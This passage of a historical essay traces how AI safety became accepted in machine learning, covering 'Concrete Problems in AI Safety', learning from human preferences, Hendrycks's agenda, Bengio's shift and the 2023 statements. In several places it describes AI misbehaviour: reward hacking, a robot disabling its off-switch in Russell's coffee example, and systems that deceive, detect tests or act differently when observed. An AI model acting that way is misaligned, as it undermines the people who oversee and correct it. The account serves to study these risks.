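These are small accidents, but the reasoning behind the first is the same as in Russell's argument about wrong objectives.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turns concern about side effects into research questions. Under the obvious remedy, penalising a robot for any change to the room since it started work, the robot would try to prevent changes made by other people too. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still limits the penalty to the robot's own effects, but this fails when standing still is dangerous, as when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence, measured by how precisely its actions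 control its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts for a single bit, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. The penalty could also lead the robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

Amodei and colleagues proposed first experiments on the problems they left open, and a doctoral student could have started any of them within a week. For side effects, they suggested having a simulated agent move a block through a room full of vases, rearranged each time, and testing whether it learned to avoid them without being told to. For oversight, they suggested showing a system its reward in only 10% of episodes and checking whether it learned nearly as fast as usual. For distributional shift, they suggested building a speech recogniser that accurately estimates its own reliability on noisy or accented recordings.

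"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately keeps superintelligence out of its discussion. It argues that extreme scenarios are unnecessary and lead to speculative, imprecise arguments, as critics had complained. Its review of related work puts Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) under the heading "Futurist Community". The older worry still appears in the pages on reward hacking, which note that when a system's reward depends on a person, the system has an incentive to "coerce or harm them". The paper also cites the off-switch game and calls shutdown an interesting problem in its own right.

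*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reviews at length the sizable literatures on two of its five problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, which were already respectable research topics. Side effects and reward hacking had little prior literature. Grouping all five problems under the name "AI safety" gave the newer and stranger ones some of the credibility of the established ones.

### A preprint with more than 3,600 citations

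"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016), the best-known paper in the field, appears never to have passed peer review. Google's research site lists it only as a preprint. This is not very surprising, because the paper reports no experiments and the leading conferences had no track for position papers in 2016.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* became a standard reference. An undated blog post, *concrete problems in ai safety*, which was online by August 2025, lists 3,661 Google Scholar citations, and the number has presumably grown since. Two years after the paper appeared, Sodhani (2018) still considered it one of the most important pieces on the subject in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a guest post for the Future of Life Institute. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark paper", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024)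 still uses its list of problems.

Citations measure attention, and some of that attention was critical. According to the blog post, the proposed solutions are much less concrete than the problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems with real cases to find difficulties that the 2016 categories don't adequately cover. This is a fair test, since the 2016 paper's main example is fictional. But critics who examine the list problem by problem are treating it as part of the field's literature, which most AI researchers had not done with Bostrom's book.

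If reviewers did not give "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" its standing, its authors' employers may well have. In 2016 few groups in deep learning were as admired as Google Brain. "Concrete Problems" thanks Google Brain for encouraging its authors to publish, and Peter Norvig, Jeff Dean and Ilya Sutskever for comments or discussions. None of these people endorsed a claim about the end of humanity, but a sceptical reader could see that serious engineers at a serious company thought the subject worth their time, and this worked much like an endorsement.

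A rival agenda by Jessica Taylor and others at MIRI, published the same year as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, offers a rough comparison. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) notes that the MIRI paper considers similar topics, but that paper never became a standard reference in machine learning. The difference in employers probably explains part of this. Taylor and her co-authors also wrote more abstractly and offered fewer experiments, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the employer from the effect of how the paper was written.

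The origins of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" fit more than one explanation of how safety gained its standing. Christiano worked on the paper with a grant from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme, so money raised on the strength of senior signatures on the open letter paid for some of his time on some of the most influential writing in the field. The other five authors don't credit such a grant. The paper bases much of its argument on rapid progress in AI. Its introduction cites advances in vision, video games, self-driving cars and the game of Go, and argues that safety problems will grow as systems become more autonomous.

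In this case, the peer-reviewed route to academic standing began with a preprint. Machine learning researchers first accepted the agenda by reading and citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which came from people they respected. Peer review came later, when they and others submitted papers on individual problems from its list.

### The first workshops and a change of tone

Workshops gave these researchers a place to meet. Victoria Krakovna, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and later joined DeepMind, said on the panel *Current Issues in AI Safety* that AI safety and machine learning had been very separate communities, and that just getting them to talk to each other took a lot of work. The institute ran its own conferences to bring them together. In June 2016, the month the preprint appeared, ICML hosted a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a title unlikely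 to deter researchers who disliked talk of superintelligence. Steinhardt was one of the organisers, and NeurIPS hosted another edition that December.

Workshop papers get only light review, but a place on the official conference programme was still valuable for a subject that many researchers had laughed at.

David Krueger, the Montréal doctoral student who remembered colleagues dismissing Russell, thinks the tone changed around this time. On the same panel as Krakovna, he described machine learning researchers of the mid-2010s as very hostile to the idea. He has since written that *Concrete Problems* and the first AI safety workshop at a top machine learning conference gave the subject some legitimacy, and that by 2016 people had mostly stopped mocking him openly.

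Polite disinterest replaced the mockery. As Krueger reconstructs a typical conversation, he would tell a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. The stranger would say that this was cool, and that they worked on computer vision. He felt like a cult member whose acquaintances kept changing the subject. Most researchers still thought he was probably wasting his time, but they didn't mind, since research is often speculative.

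This is only Krueger's memory, and he had hoped for much more than he got. He also can't say how much of the change was due to the preprint, since Russell, Hawking and the signatories of the open letter had spoken out in the two years before it. But his account fits what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had asked of other researchers, which was only to accept a set of technical problems. Krueger concluded that the next big change would come from technology, when language models made the old concerns practical.

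### Learning what people want from their choices

Within a year Christiano and Amodei, by then both at OpenAI, had a method for one of the five problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) studied how to train a system towards a goal that people can recognise but can't write down as a score. Three of the six authors were at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg. The paper appeared at the main NeurIPS conference that year.

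A person could reward the system by hand, but reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for anyone to watch. So the researchers trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what the person would approve of. Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in its simulated world and learns to maximise the predicted reward. The method picks pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The reward model adjusts to fit the person's choices.

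To fit the model, the researchers needed a link between scores and choices. Let R(A) be the reward that the model predicts for clip A, summed over every step of the clip, and R(B) the same for clip B. The model's probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks A. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if she picks A and about 1.31 if she picks B, in which case the model's scores shift in B's favour. Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding five points to both would change nothing. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

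Raters also make mistakes, and the plain formula penalizes the model heavily for them. If the model scores A ten points above B and a rater clicks B by accident, the penalty is about 10. The researchers therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. The model then never gives either choice less than a 5% chance, and the penalty for the same mistake is about 3.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, a goal that is hard to define with a formula. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and do it again. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show that people with no knowledge of the system could have taught it.

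In the other experiments, contractors provided most of the human feedback after reading a one- or two-sentence description of each task. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without seeing the true score. They did less well on seven Atari games. With 5,500 human comparisons, they learned something on most of the games and beat ordinary training on one, the driving game Enduro, but they couldn't get past the first level of Qbert.

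When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. This was the kind of reward hacking *Concrete Problems* had described, in a system built to avoid badly written rewards. The remedy was to keep asking people about new behaviour throughout training, which works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad by looking at it.

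### What the reviewers accepted

Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for the work. They cited Bostrom and Russell on the gap between human values and machine objectives, and wrote that closing it would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns. They also wanted to make reinforcement learning useful for tasks without a ready-made score, and a reviewer could accept the paper for that reason alone. Other researchers had been training systems on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, so the method belonged to an existing area of research. The paper's new contribution was making it work with deep networks at an affordable price.

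Reputation probably helped here too. The preprint was public in June 2017, months before the conference, and carried the names of its authors and two famous laboratories. Reviewers who had seen it would have known whose work they were judging. Reputation mattered less to the method's later uptake, because other groups could check it cheaply. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for this kind of learning, builds on the 2017 framework, and chatbot developers later adopted a method derived from that framework.

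This paper comes closer than any other safety paper of the period to showing that peer-reviewed work can win over a field by itself. However, it won the field over to its method, and a method that makes systems more useful spreads whether or not its users worry about safety. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author objected to this kind of training on those grounds. They argued that people prefer smarter models, so a system that learns to please them tends to become more capable as well as better behaved. By that argument, much of the paper's success should count towards the standing of AI in general rather than AI safety.

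### Hendrycks and the third of the field

Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Nicholas Carlini of Google and with Schulman and Steinhardt, who had co-written the 2016 list. The paper, posted in September 2021, revises that list "with the benefit of five years of hindsight" and sorts the problems into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

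Their own example of a wet floor illustrates the scheme. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable to hazards, just as young adults are less likely than the elderly to be badly injured if they slip. Monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, as a warning sign keeps people off the floor. Systemic safety improves the setting in which people use AI, as a fan dries the floor faster, and one way to do this is to strengthen cybersecurity. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous, like a floor that isn't slippery when wet.

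Most of the new material came from large language models. GPT-3 had learned arithmetic as it was scaled up, though nobody had trained it to, and Hendrycks and colleagues asked what other abilities might appear unexpectedly. They suggested scanning models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour that changes under observation. As precedents, they cited digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" during tests and Volkswagen cars that cheated on emissions checks. They wrote that an advanced system might deceive people simply because deception helped it win their approval. They mentioned self-preservation and power-seeking in only one sentence, citing the off-switch game.

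That brevity was a tactic, as Hendrycks explained in a comment on the paper for the Alignment Newsletter. The paper avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so as not to alienate readers, and hinted at existential risks or used "permanent catastrophe" instead. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, because thousands of small improvements need thousands of people, and he thought an agenda solely about AGI would never attract them. He planned to win researchers over with interesting problems and by making safety work "rewarded with prestige", and did not expect philosophical arguments to persuade them. He also told the existing safety community to stop sneering at people who worked on nearer problems, and to welcome good researchers who didn't post on its forums or share its interest in effective altruism.

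The 2022 forum post goes through many of the same problems as the 2021 paper and explains how each one bears on existential risk. Hendrycks and his co-author said in the post that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk. Hendrycks therefore disclosed his motives, but to a different audience. This makes the reception of the 2021 paper hard to interpret, because a researcher who took up anomaly detection after reading it may never have learned that Hendrycks saw the work as a way to reduce existential risk.

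His definition of safety also included subjects that were already popular. An appendix rated each problem for importance, tractability and neglect. Adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) received the lowest score for neglect, which was reserved for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Calling this work safety immediately enlarged the field without changing what anybody did. It also gave researchers in a prestigious area a reason to see the other problems on the list as related to their own, as intended. *Concrete Problems* had done something similar with safe exploration.

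Hendrycks could ask for this partly because he had his own publication record. *Unsolved Problems* cites at least eight of his papers from leading machine learning or computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2021, five of them from ICLR. Several introduced benchmarks, standard tests that let research groups compare their results. One, written with the former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, measures how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures. Another tests whether language models can predict human moral judgements.

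The most successful was *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (MMLU), a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. For several years, developers routinely reported MMLU scores when they released a new language model. The exam made Hendrycks well known throughout the field, but it tests knowledge, so its popularity is weak evidence of interest in safety. *Unsolved Problems* cites it in support of teaching law to models that will work in legal settings.

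Benchmarks suited his strategy because machine learning already rewards people for beating a score. The first of the three pillars in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, the overview of the series that includes the 2022 post, is following the research habits of machine learning. According to the overview, it is unsafe for a large community to work on safety research that also makes models more capable.

In 2022 Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit whose *Field Building* page offers researchers workshops, competitions, fellowships and social events. That December he helped to organise an ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS, which offered cash prizes, including some for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk. The conference also ran a contest to find hidden backdoors in neural networks, much as *Unsolved Problems* had proposed. The prizes for discussing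 existential risk were a change of tactics from 2021, when *Unsolved Problems* had left the subject implicit. Because authors could win money for these discussions, they are weak evidence of what the authors believed.

Of the three efforts, this one relied least on its leader's seniority. A doctoral student with accepted papers led it, although co-authors at Google and OpenAI added to its standing. He held fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation. Rapid progress in language models also helped. Hendrycks said he had started planning the paper five years earlier and had needed about a year after GPT-3 to reorient himself.

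He also noticed that inverse reinforcement learning, the basis of Russell's programme at Berkeley, had gone from very popular to neglected, perhaps because progress was so hard. By Silva and Oduro's count, which uses a narrower definition than his, less than a third of the field turned to safety.

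## Yoshua Bengio, 2014–2023: what changed his mind

Hendrycks thought that philosophical arguments would not win over machine learning researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, is a good test of that view because he knew the arguments for years before he acted on them. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Nobody could dismiss him as a specialist in an outdated kind of AI, as Krueger's colleagues had dismissed Russell. His changing views are also easy to date because journalists had been asking him about dangerous AI since at least 2015.

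### A student who hoped to be proved wrong

Krueger was already worried when he arrived in Montréal to study under Bengio. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Hinton's online lectures had persuaded him in 2012 that deep learning might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He hoped to learn that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but found that hardly any of them had thought about it.

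Bengio supervised Krueger's master's degree, and a colleague, Aaron Courville, supervised Krueger's doctorate. The journalist Garrison Lovely asked Bengio about this period in an autumn 2023 interview, published in Obsolete as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. Bengio recalled that Krueger had been very concerned and admitted that he "didn't really pay too much attention". He had assumed that the danger was too distant for anyone to do much about, and that AI would bring great benefits long before it arrived.

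At the time, journalists quoted Bengio as a sceptic. *Popular Science*'s *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) used his answers, along with LeCun's, to argue that Gates was wrong to fear superintelligence, though it acknowledged that Bengio had not ruled out danger in the distant future. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), Bengio said that some people were grossly overestimating progress. Machines learned slowly, from millions of examples and in very specialised ways, so he saw no prospect of one improving itself until people lost control of it. He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses. But when Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio said "Absolutely".

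In the same interview he said that to understand language, a machine would have to read a paragraph and answer any question about it as a person would. He thought the field was still far from that.

Readers of the forum LessWrong disagreed about where this left him. V_V (2016), in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, put him alongside Ng and LeCun among the public sceptics. Jacob Steinhardt, who was about to co-write *Concrete Problems*, replied that it was unproductive to assign such researchers to a side. Krueger, by then a doctoral student, added that he had raised the subject with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue", but did not say which argument had persuaded him. Bengio's public statements suggest that he had moved from indifference to approval. He thought it good that somebody studied the risk, and he did not feel threatened by it.

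### The 2017 grant to his institute

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy, which also funded Russell's Berkeley centre, granted $2.4 million over four years to Bengio's institute, now called Mila (*Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, 2017). Bengio and his co-investigators received $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University received $800,000. The researchers had said they could use these amounts productively on AI safety, with Bengio's share coming to $400,000 a year.

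Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly because it understood that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in Bengio's laboratory before moving to other universities or companies, so students who learned about safety there would take the subject with them. It also hoped the laboratory would provide leadership for the wider machine learning community. Its staff had met Bengio and several of his students, and reported significant overlap between his perspective on AI safety and their own.

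Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reservations about parts of Bengio's research plan. Open Philanthropy was not especially worried, because it expected disagreement in a new field, and it left him free to change direction. It said in advance that it would probably renew the grant in 2020 if the research was going well and the two sides understood each other better, but probably not if Bengio spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising.

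It is difficult to say which safety papers came from the grant, because Open Philanthropy did not name Bengio's proposed projects and said it would publish notes on its yearly conversations with him only if they warranted it. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls working in those years on a declaration on responsible AI and for international bodies concerned with AI's social effects, but he doesn't mention the grant. He describes his research programme as an attempt to give deep learning the ability to reason deliberately, and says he was content to continue it. The grant may well have helped his students work on safety, but it seems to have had little effect on what he chose to study.

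Much of Bengio's change of mind came before the Future of Life Institute's conference in the year of the grant. He had signed the institute's open letter in 2015 and told Knight in January 2016 that people ought to be discussing the consequences. One forum commenter, welcoming the grant, credited the conference with the change and wrote that Bengio had been dismissive of the issue when they spoke about three years earlier. The commenter may have been right that he had changed since 2014.

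The change was also smaller than the commenter supposed. In an interview for Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), published the year after the grant, he said he was not concerned about runaway superintelligence, which was "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He thought such fears might be distracting people from autonomous weapons, political advertising and biased data. He was happy for others to study the question, which is probably what Open Philanthropy's staff had heard when they found that his views overlapped with theirs. The conference may have made him more willing to let his laboratory take part, but it did not persuade him that the danger was real.

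### Accepting Russell's argument and carrying on

In 2019 Bengio evaluated a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He wrote in 2023 that he had understood the argument about misaligned objectives intellectually without absorbing what it meant for his own career. He had stayed calm because he still expected human-level AI to be decades or centuries away. That would give society plenty of time to enjoy the benefits first, he thought, and the eventual systems would probably be so unlike current ones that nobody could design safety measures for them yet. These were roughly Ng's two objections, to which *Human Compatible* is the best-known reply.

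A public debate on Facebook from the same year supports his memory. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange that followed. Russell described a simple decision problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and it has a button that would switch off the human.

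Suppose the reward is 1 and the human has a 1% chance of intervening. A robot that leaves the human alone expects 0.99, and one that presses the button expects 1. The objective gives the human no value, so pressing the button is the better plan however small the chance of interference. Zador objected that killing people is risky, since others may retaliate. If they had a 5% chance of destroying the robot before it finished, pressing would be worth only 0.95 and the robot would leave the human alone. Russell answered that this was a different problem from the one he had defined. He had set out only to show that the dangerous behaviour needs no built-in hatred or desire for power.

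Bengio pressed LeCun to respond to Russell and then summarised both sides. He thought the dispute was mainly about whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values. LeCun and Zador, he suggested, might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving it, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio was not certain that people could solve it, though it seemed reasonable to him to think that they would. He liked Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want, and he called for more research, but he wrote that such powerful machines were "not for tomorrow". By 2019 he had accepted most of Russell's reasoning, and their disagreement about urgency was mainly about when such machines would arrive.

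### ChatGPT and a shorter timeline

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some that suggested it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it worked in general. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and that they usually at least appeared to reason. In 2016, he had told Knight that a similar ability was far away.

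GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, reasoned better still. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mainly used more computing power and more or better data. In earlier papers he had argued that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that current systems lacked, and he had spent more than two years on a new training method that might supply them. If scale had achieved this much, and the rest might come from work already under way, human-level AI could be close. He shortened his estimate of when it would arrive from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

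He did not derive these numbers from a model, and in the same essay he wrote that no mathematical model could settle such questions. Five years earlier he had refused to give Ford any date, because "we have no clue". Part of his reasoning rested on his own unfinished research, which outsiders could not assess. Because he was judging his own specialty, his estimate is better evidence than the physicist Stephen Hawking's opinion, but other experts saw the same systems and drew different conclusions.

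In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* quotes his explanation that AI had accelerated unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. He also had newer worries about misuse, because people could cheaply retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes and the program AutoGPT had turned a chatbot into an agent that could pursue goals on the internet.

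Bengio then started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, a conclusion he called critically important.

This order counts against the idea that technical papers led to his endorsement. In his account, he names a book, two chatbots and AutoGPT, and he did most of his reading on safety after he was already worried. He had once assumed that engineers would simply build intelligent machines to do what people wanted. The papers influenced him mainly because, in reading them, he found that nobody had shown how to do this.

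Bengio told Lovely that Russell's book had begun to show him that the problem was not easy. When his timeline changed, the rest followed "like, one plus one equals two". Nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, and it might arrive within a few years. He got the first point from Russell, but it had not been enough to change his work in 2019. The second came from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which might have seemed only exciting to someone who had never heard the argument about control. Krueger's influence is harder to isolate. He made sure Bengio heard the idea early, and Bengio thanked him and fourteen other people at the end of the 2023 essay. Their conversations may have made the book easier to take seriously, but Bengio does not say so.

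Lovely also asked how the rest of the field had changed. Bengio laughed as he guessed that perhaps 0.1% of people in machine learning used to pay attention to existential risk and that "maybe now it's 5%". He said most researchers were still uncomfortable with the question, partly because the risks seem slight until one has read about them. His own history suggests that reading alone was not enough, since he had read Russell's book more than three years before he changed course.

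### Geoffrey Hinton's reasons

Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. He had changed his mind at least as much as Bengio had. In 2018 he had told Ford that people should worry about someone making a deadly virus in a laboratory, "not ultra-intelligent systems".

Bengio says Hinton's talk at Cambridge that month gave the clearest account of why AI would not stop at human level. Copies of a neural network can learn from different data and then share what they have learned by exchanging changes to their weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. People have to share knowledge through language, and speech carries about 39 bits per second. For a fairly small network with a billion weights, each stored in 32 bits, a complete set of changes is 32 billion bits. Computers can transfer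 that in seconds, while a person would have to talk nonstop for about 26 years. Machines that had only matched the principles of human intelligence would therefore soon surpass people, because they could pool far more experience.

The argument explains why AI might become much more capable than people. It doesn't show that such systems would be hostile or impossible to control, so something like Russell's argument is also needed. It also rests on facts about computer hardware that had been known for decades. Recent progress had made those facts newly important by suggesting that digital networks could learn something like understanding.

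Both men reasoned mainly from what the new systems could do. Neither man's explanation depends on a safety experiment, although either could have cited results from the previous seven years of research on reward hacking and off-switches.

In late August 2023 Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Both expected AI to outperform people at all tasks within 5 to 20 years. That is good evidence that neither was simply following the other, but weaker evidence that they were right, because Hinton had been Bengio's mentor, they had built the same kind of AI, and both were reacting to the same few products. LeCun shared most of that background and had argued the point directly with Russell, yet he did not join their warning. So progress in AI was not enough by itself to bring about an endorsement, even from the people best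 placed to understand it.

### How far to trust a convert

Interviews from before Bengio changed his mind confirm the main points of his later account. He thought the danger remote in 2016 and 2018, and he took Russell's argument seriously in 2019. His statement on signing the 2023 letter gives the same reason as his later essay. These records are a useful check because people who have changed their minds tend to remember being moved by good evidence, and may exaggerate how wrong they used to be because a sharper contrast makes a better story.

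Some details fit less well with the story of a sudden conversion. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, Bengio wrote that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, which is difficult to square with his admission that he had paid little attention to Krueger. He told Lovely that he had realised only "more recently" that bad actors might build unsafe AI even if researchers knew how to build it safely. But he had already asked in the 2019 debate how anyone could guarantee that no single person would unleash dangerous AI on the world, so his views probably changed more gradually than that story suggests.

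Bengio offered a less flattering explanation for the delay. He wrote that he had been "somehow looking the other way", and that people who see their work as good for the world find it painful to consider that it may be destructive. If so, the long timeline may have been partly an excuse, and ChatGPT changed his mind more by removing that excuse than by giving him a new argument. Russell's book would then have persuaded him more than he was prepared to act on. Others in the field might be resisting for similar reasons, although the same kind of explanation applies to people who believe in the danger. Bengio accepted this and warned that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking. He also mentioned that his 20-month-old grandchild was very much on his mind as he thought about the risks.

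The biases matter more for his sense of urgency than for the sequence of events. He had strong professional reasons to go on believing that AI research was beneficial, and giving up that belief made him see his own career somewhat less favorably. He is therefore unlikely to have changed his mind merely to please anyone, but this isn't evidence that his estimate of 5 to 20 years is accurate.

### LawZero and Scientist AI

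Bengio told TIME that he intended to shift his research towards technical AI safety. He later founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, and serves as its scientific director. Its main project is Scientist AI. He and his colleagues outlined the idea in a 2025 preprint, and he explained it more fully in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

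Bengio thinks the usual way of training chatbots gives them unintended goals. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which may give it human drives such as self-preservation. Then they reward it for answers that people like, which teaches it to win approval. Bengio instead wants to train a system to estimate which statements are true.

The training data would be mostly the same, but sorted into two kinds. Mathematical proofs, the outputs of computer programs and scientific measurements would count as facts. Most other text would count only as evidence that somebody had said it, and the model would learn to explain why. If thousands of people wrote that the Earth is flat, the best explanation would be that they held a false belief. The model should then give a low probability to the claim that the Earth is flat, however common the claim was in its data, and report how confident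 it was in that answer. Bengio compares such a predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about whether it rains.

The predictor's first use would be as a guardrail on other AI systems. For example, if an AI agent proposed to delete a company's old files and its operators blocked any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, the deletion would be blocked if the predictor put the chance at 3%. Bengio had previously stressed that the predictor would take no actions. He now believes that developers could also turn it into an agent by using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal safely, then choosing among the actions on that basis.

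Bengio claims that such a system would have mathematical safety guarantees if its training met certain conditions. The guarantees would cover only harm the AI caused by pursuing its own goals. They would not stop someone from using it to seize power, which he now considers more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he thinks he has found a way to avoid losing control. Experiments will have to show whether engineers can meet the conditions in a large neural network. LawZero is training small models from scratch to compare with ordinary models of the same size. It is also adapting existing models, which is quicker but loses the guarantees.

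Critics doubt that the method would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to influence the most advanced systems. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while Bengio thought a full-scale model would need billions. Wiblin asked why the leading companies were not investing in Scientist AI if it might be more capable as well as more honest. Bengio answered that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods, and that they didn't really understand his proposal because he had not yet published the mathematics. His reputation had attracted millions of dollars to the idea before his peers could check its central proof.

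Safety experiments had played no visible part in his change of mind, but by then they had become part of his argument. He told Wiblin it was now scientifically clear that AI systems were likely to detect when people were testing them, so a model that seemed honest might be pretending. He also asked AI companies to run more experiments showing systems pursuing goals nobody had given them, and to make the results simple enough for the public to understand.

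## Joint statements and international reports signed by senior researchers, 2023–2026

Bengio and Hinton reached their conclusions separately, but from March 2023 senior researchers mostly issued their warnings jointly. Some of these documents are short statements that carry weight almost entirely because of who signed them. Others summarise research, so readers can also check the studies they cite.

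### Two short texts in the spring of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4. Its signatories, including Bengio and Russell, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually reached 31,810.

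The letter's signatories cited "extensive research" as evidence of the risks, and a footnote lists twelve works. Three had appeared in conference proceedings or AAAI's magazine, five were preprints, and four were books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*. The list also includes *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known AI ethics paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, Bender, Gebru and their colleagues objected that the letter dwelt on imagined future machines and neglected the harm companies were already doing.

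No leading company announced a pause. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some listed signatories denied any involvement. It also covered a white paper the British government published the same day, which promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" on AI.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks had co-founded, released the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

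The statement cites no evidence. Its organisers said that people found it hard to voice such concerns, and that the statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. Researchers who had kept their worries private for fear of ridicule could now see that others had them too. The signatures are good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but weak evidence about its size, because someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both agree with the statement.

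Others soon used the statement to support larger claims. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, cites the statement, Hinton's departure from Google and a warning from Bengio to introduce extinction risk, then proposes that the most advanced AI development take place in a single secure international facility. The company signatories also made the statement easier for sceptics to dismiss. Roose's headline credited the warning to industry leaders, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

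### LeCun, Ng and the replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed neither text. In an online discussion in April 2023, he and Andrew Ng argued against a pause and said governments should regulate products rather than research. That June he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought it did before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

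LeCun argued mainly that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, so making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. He said that human-level intelligence will take new designs, so nobody can yet make the resulting machines safe. He compared the task to building jet engines, which engineers made reliable by refining them over decades. He also held to his 2019 position that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate.

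In a 2024 essay on the arguments against taking AI safety seriously, Bengio replied that nobody can rule out human-level AI within a few years and that preparing for it may take at least as long. LeCun's comparison also depends on engineers being able to learn from failures, as they can when a jet engine explodes on a test stand. People who worry about losing control of AI think a capable system might behave well in testing and fail only when nobody can correct it.

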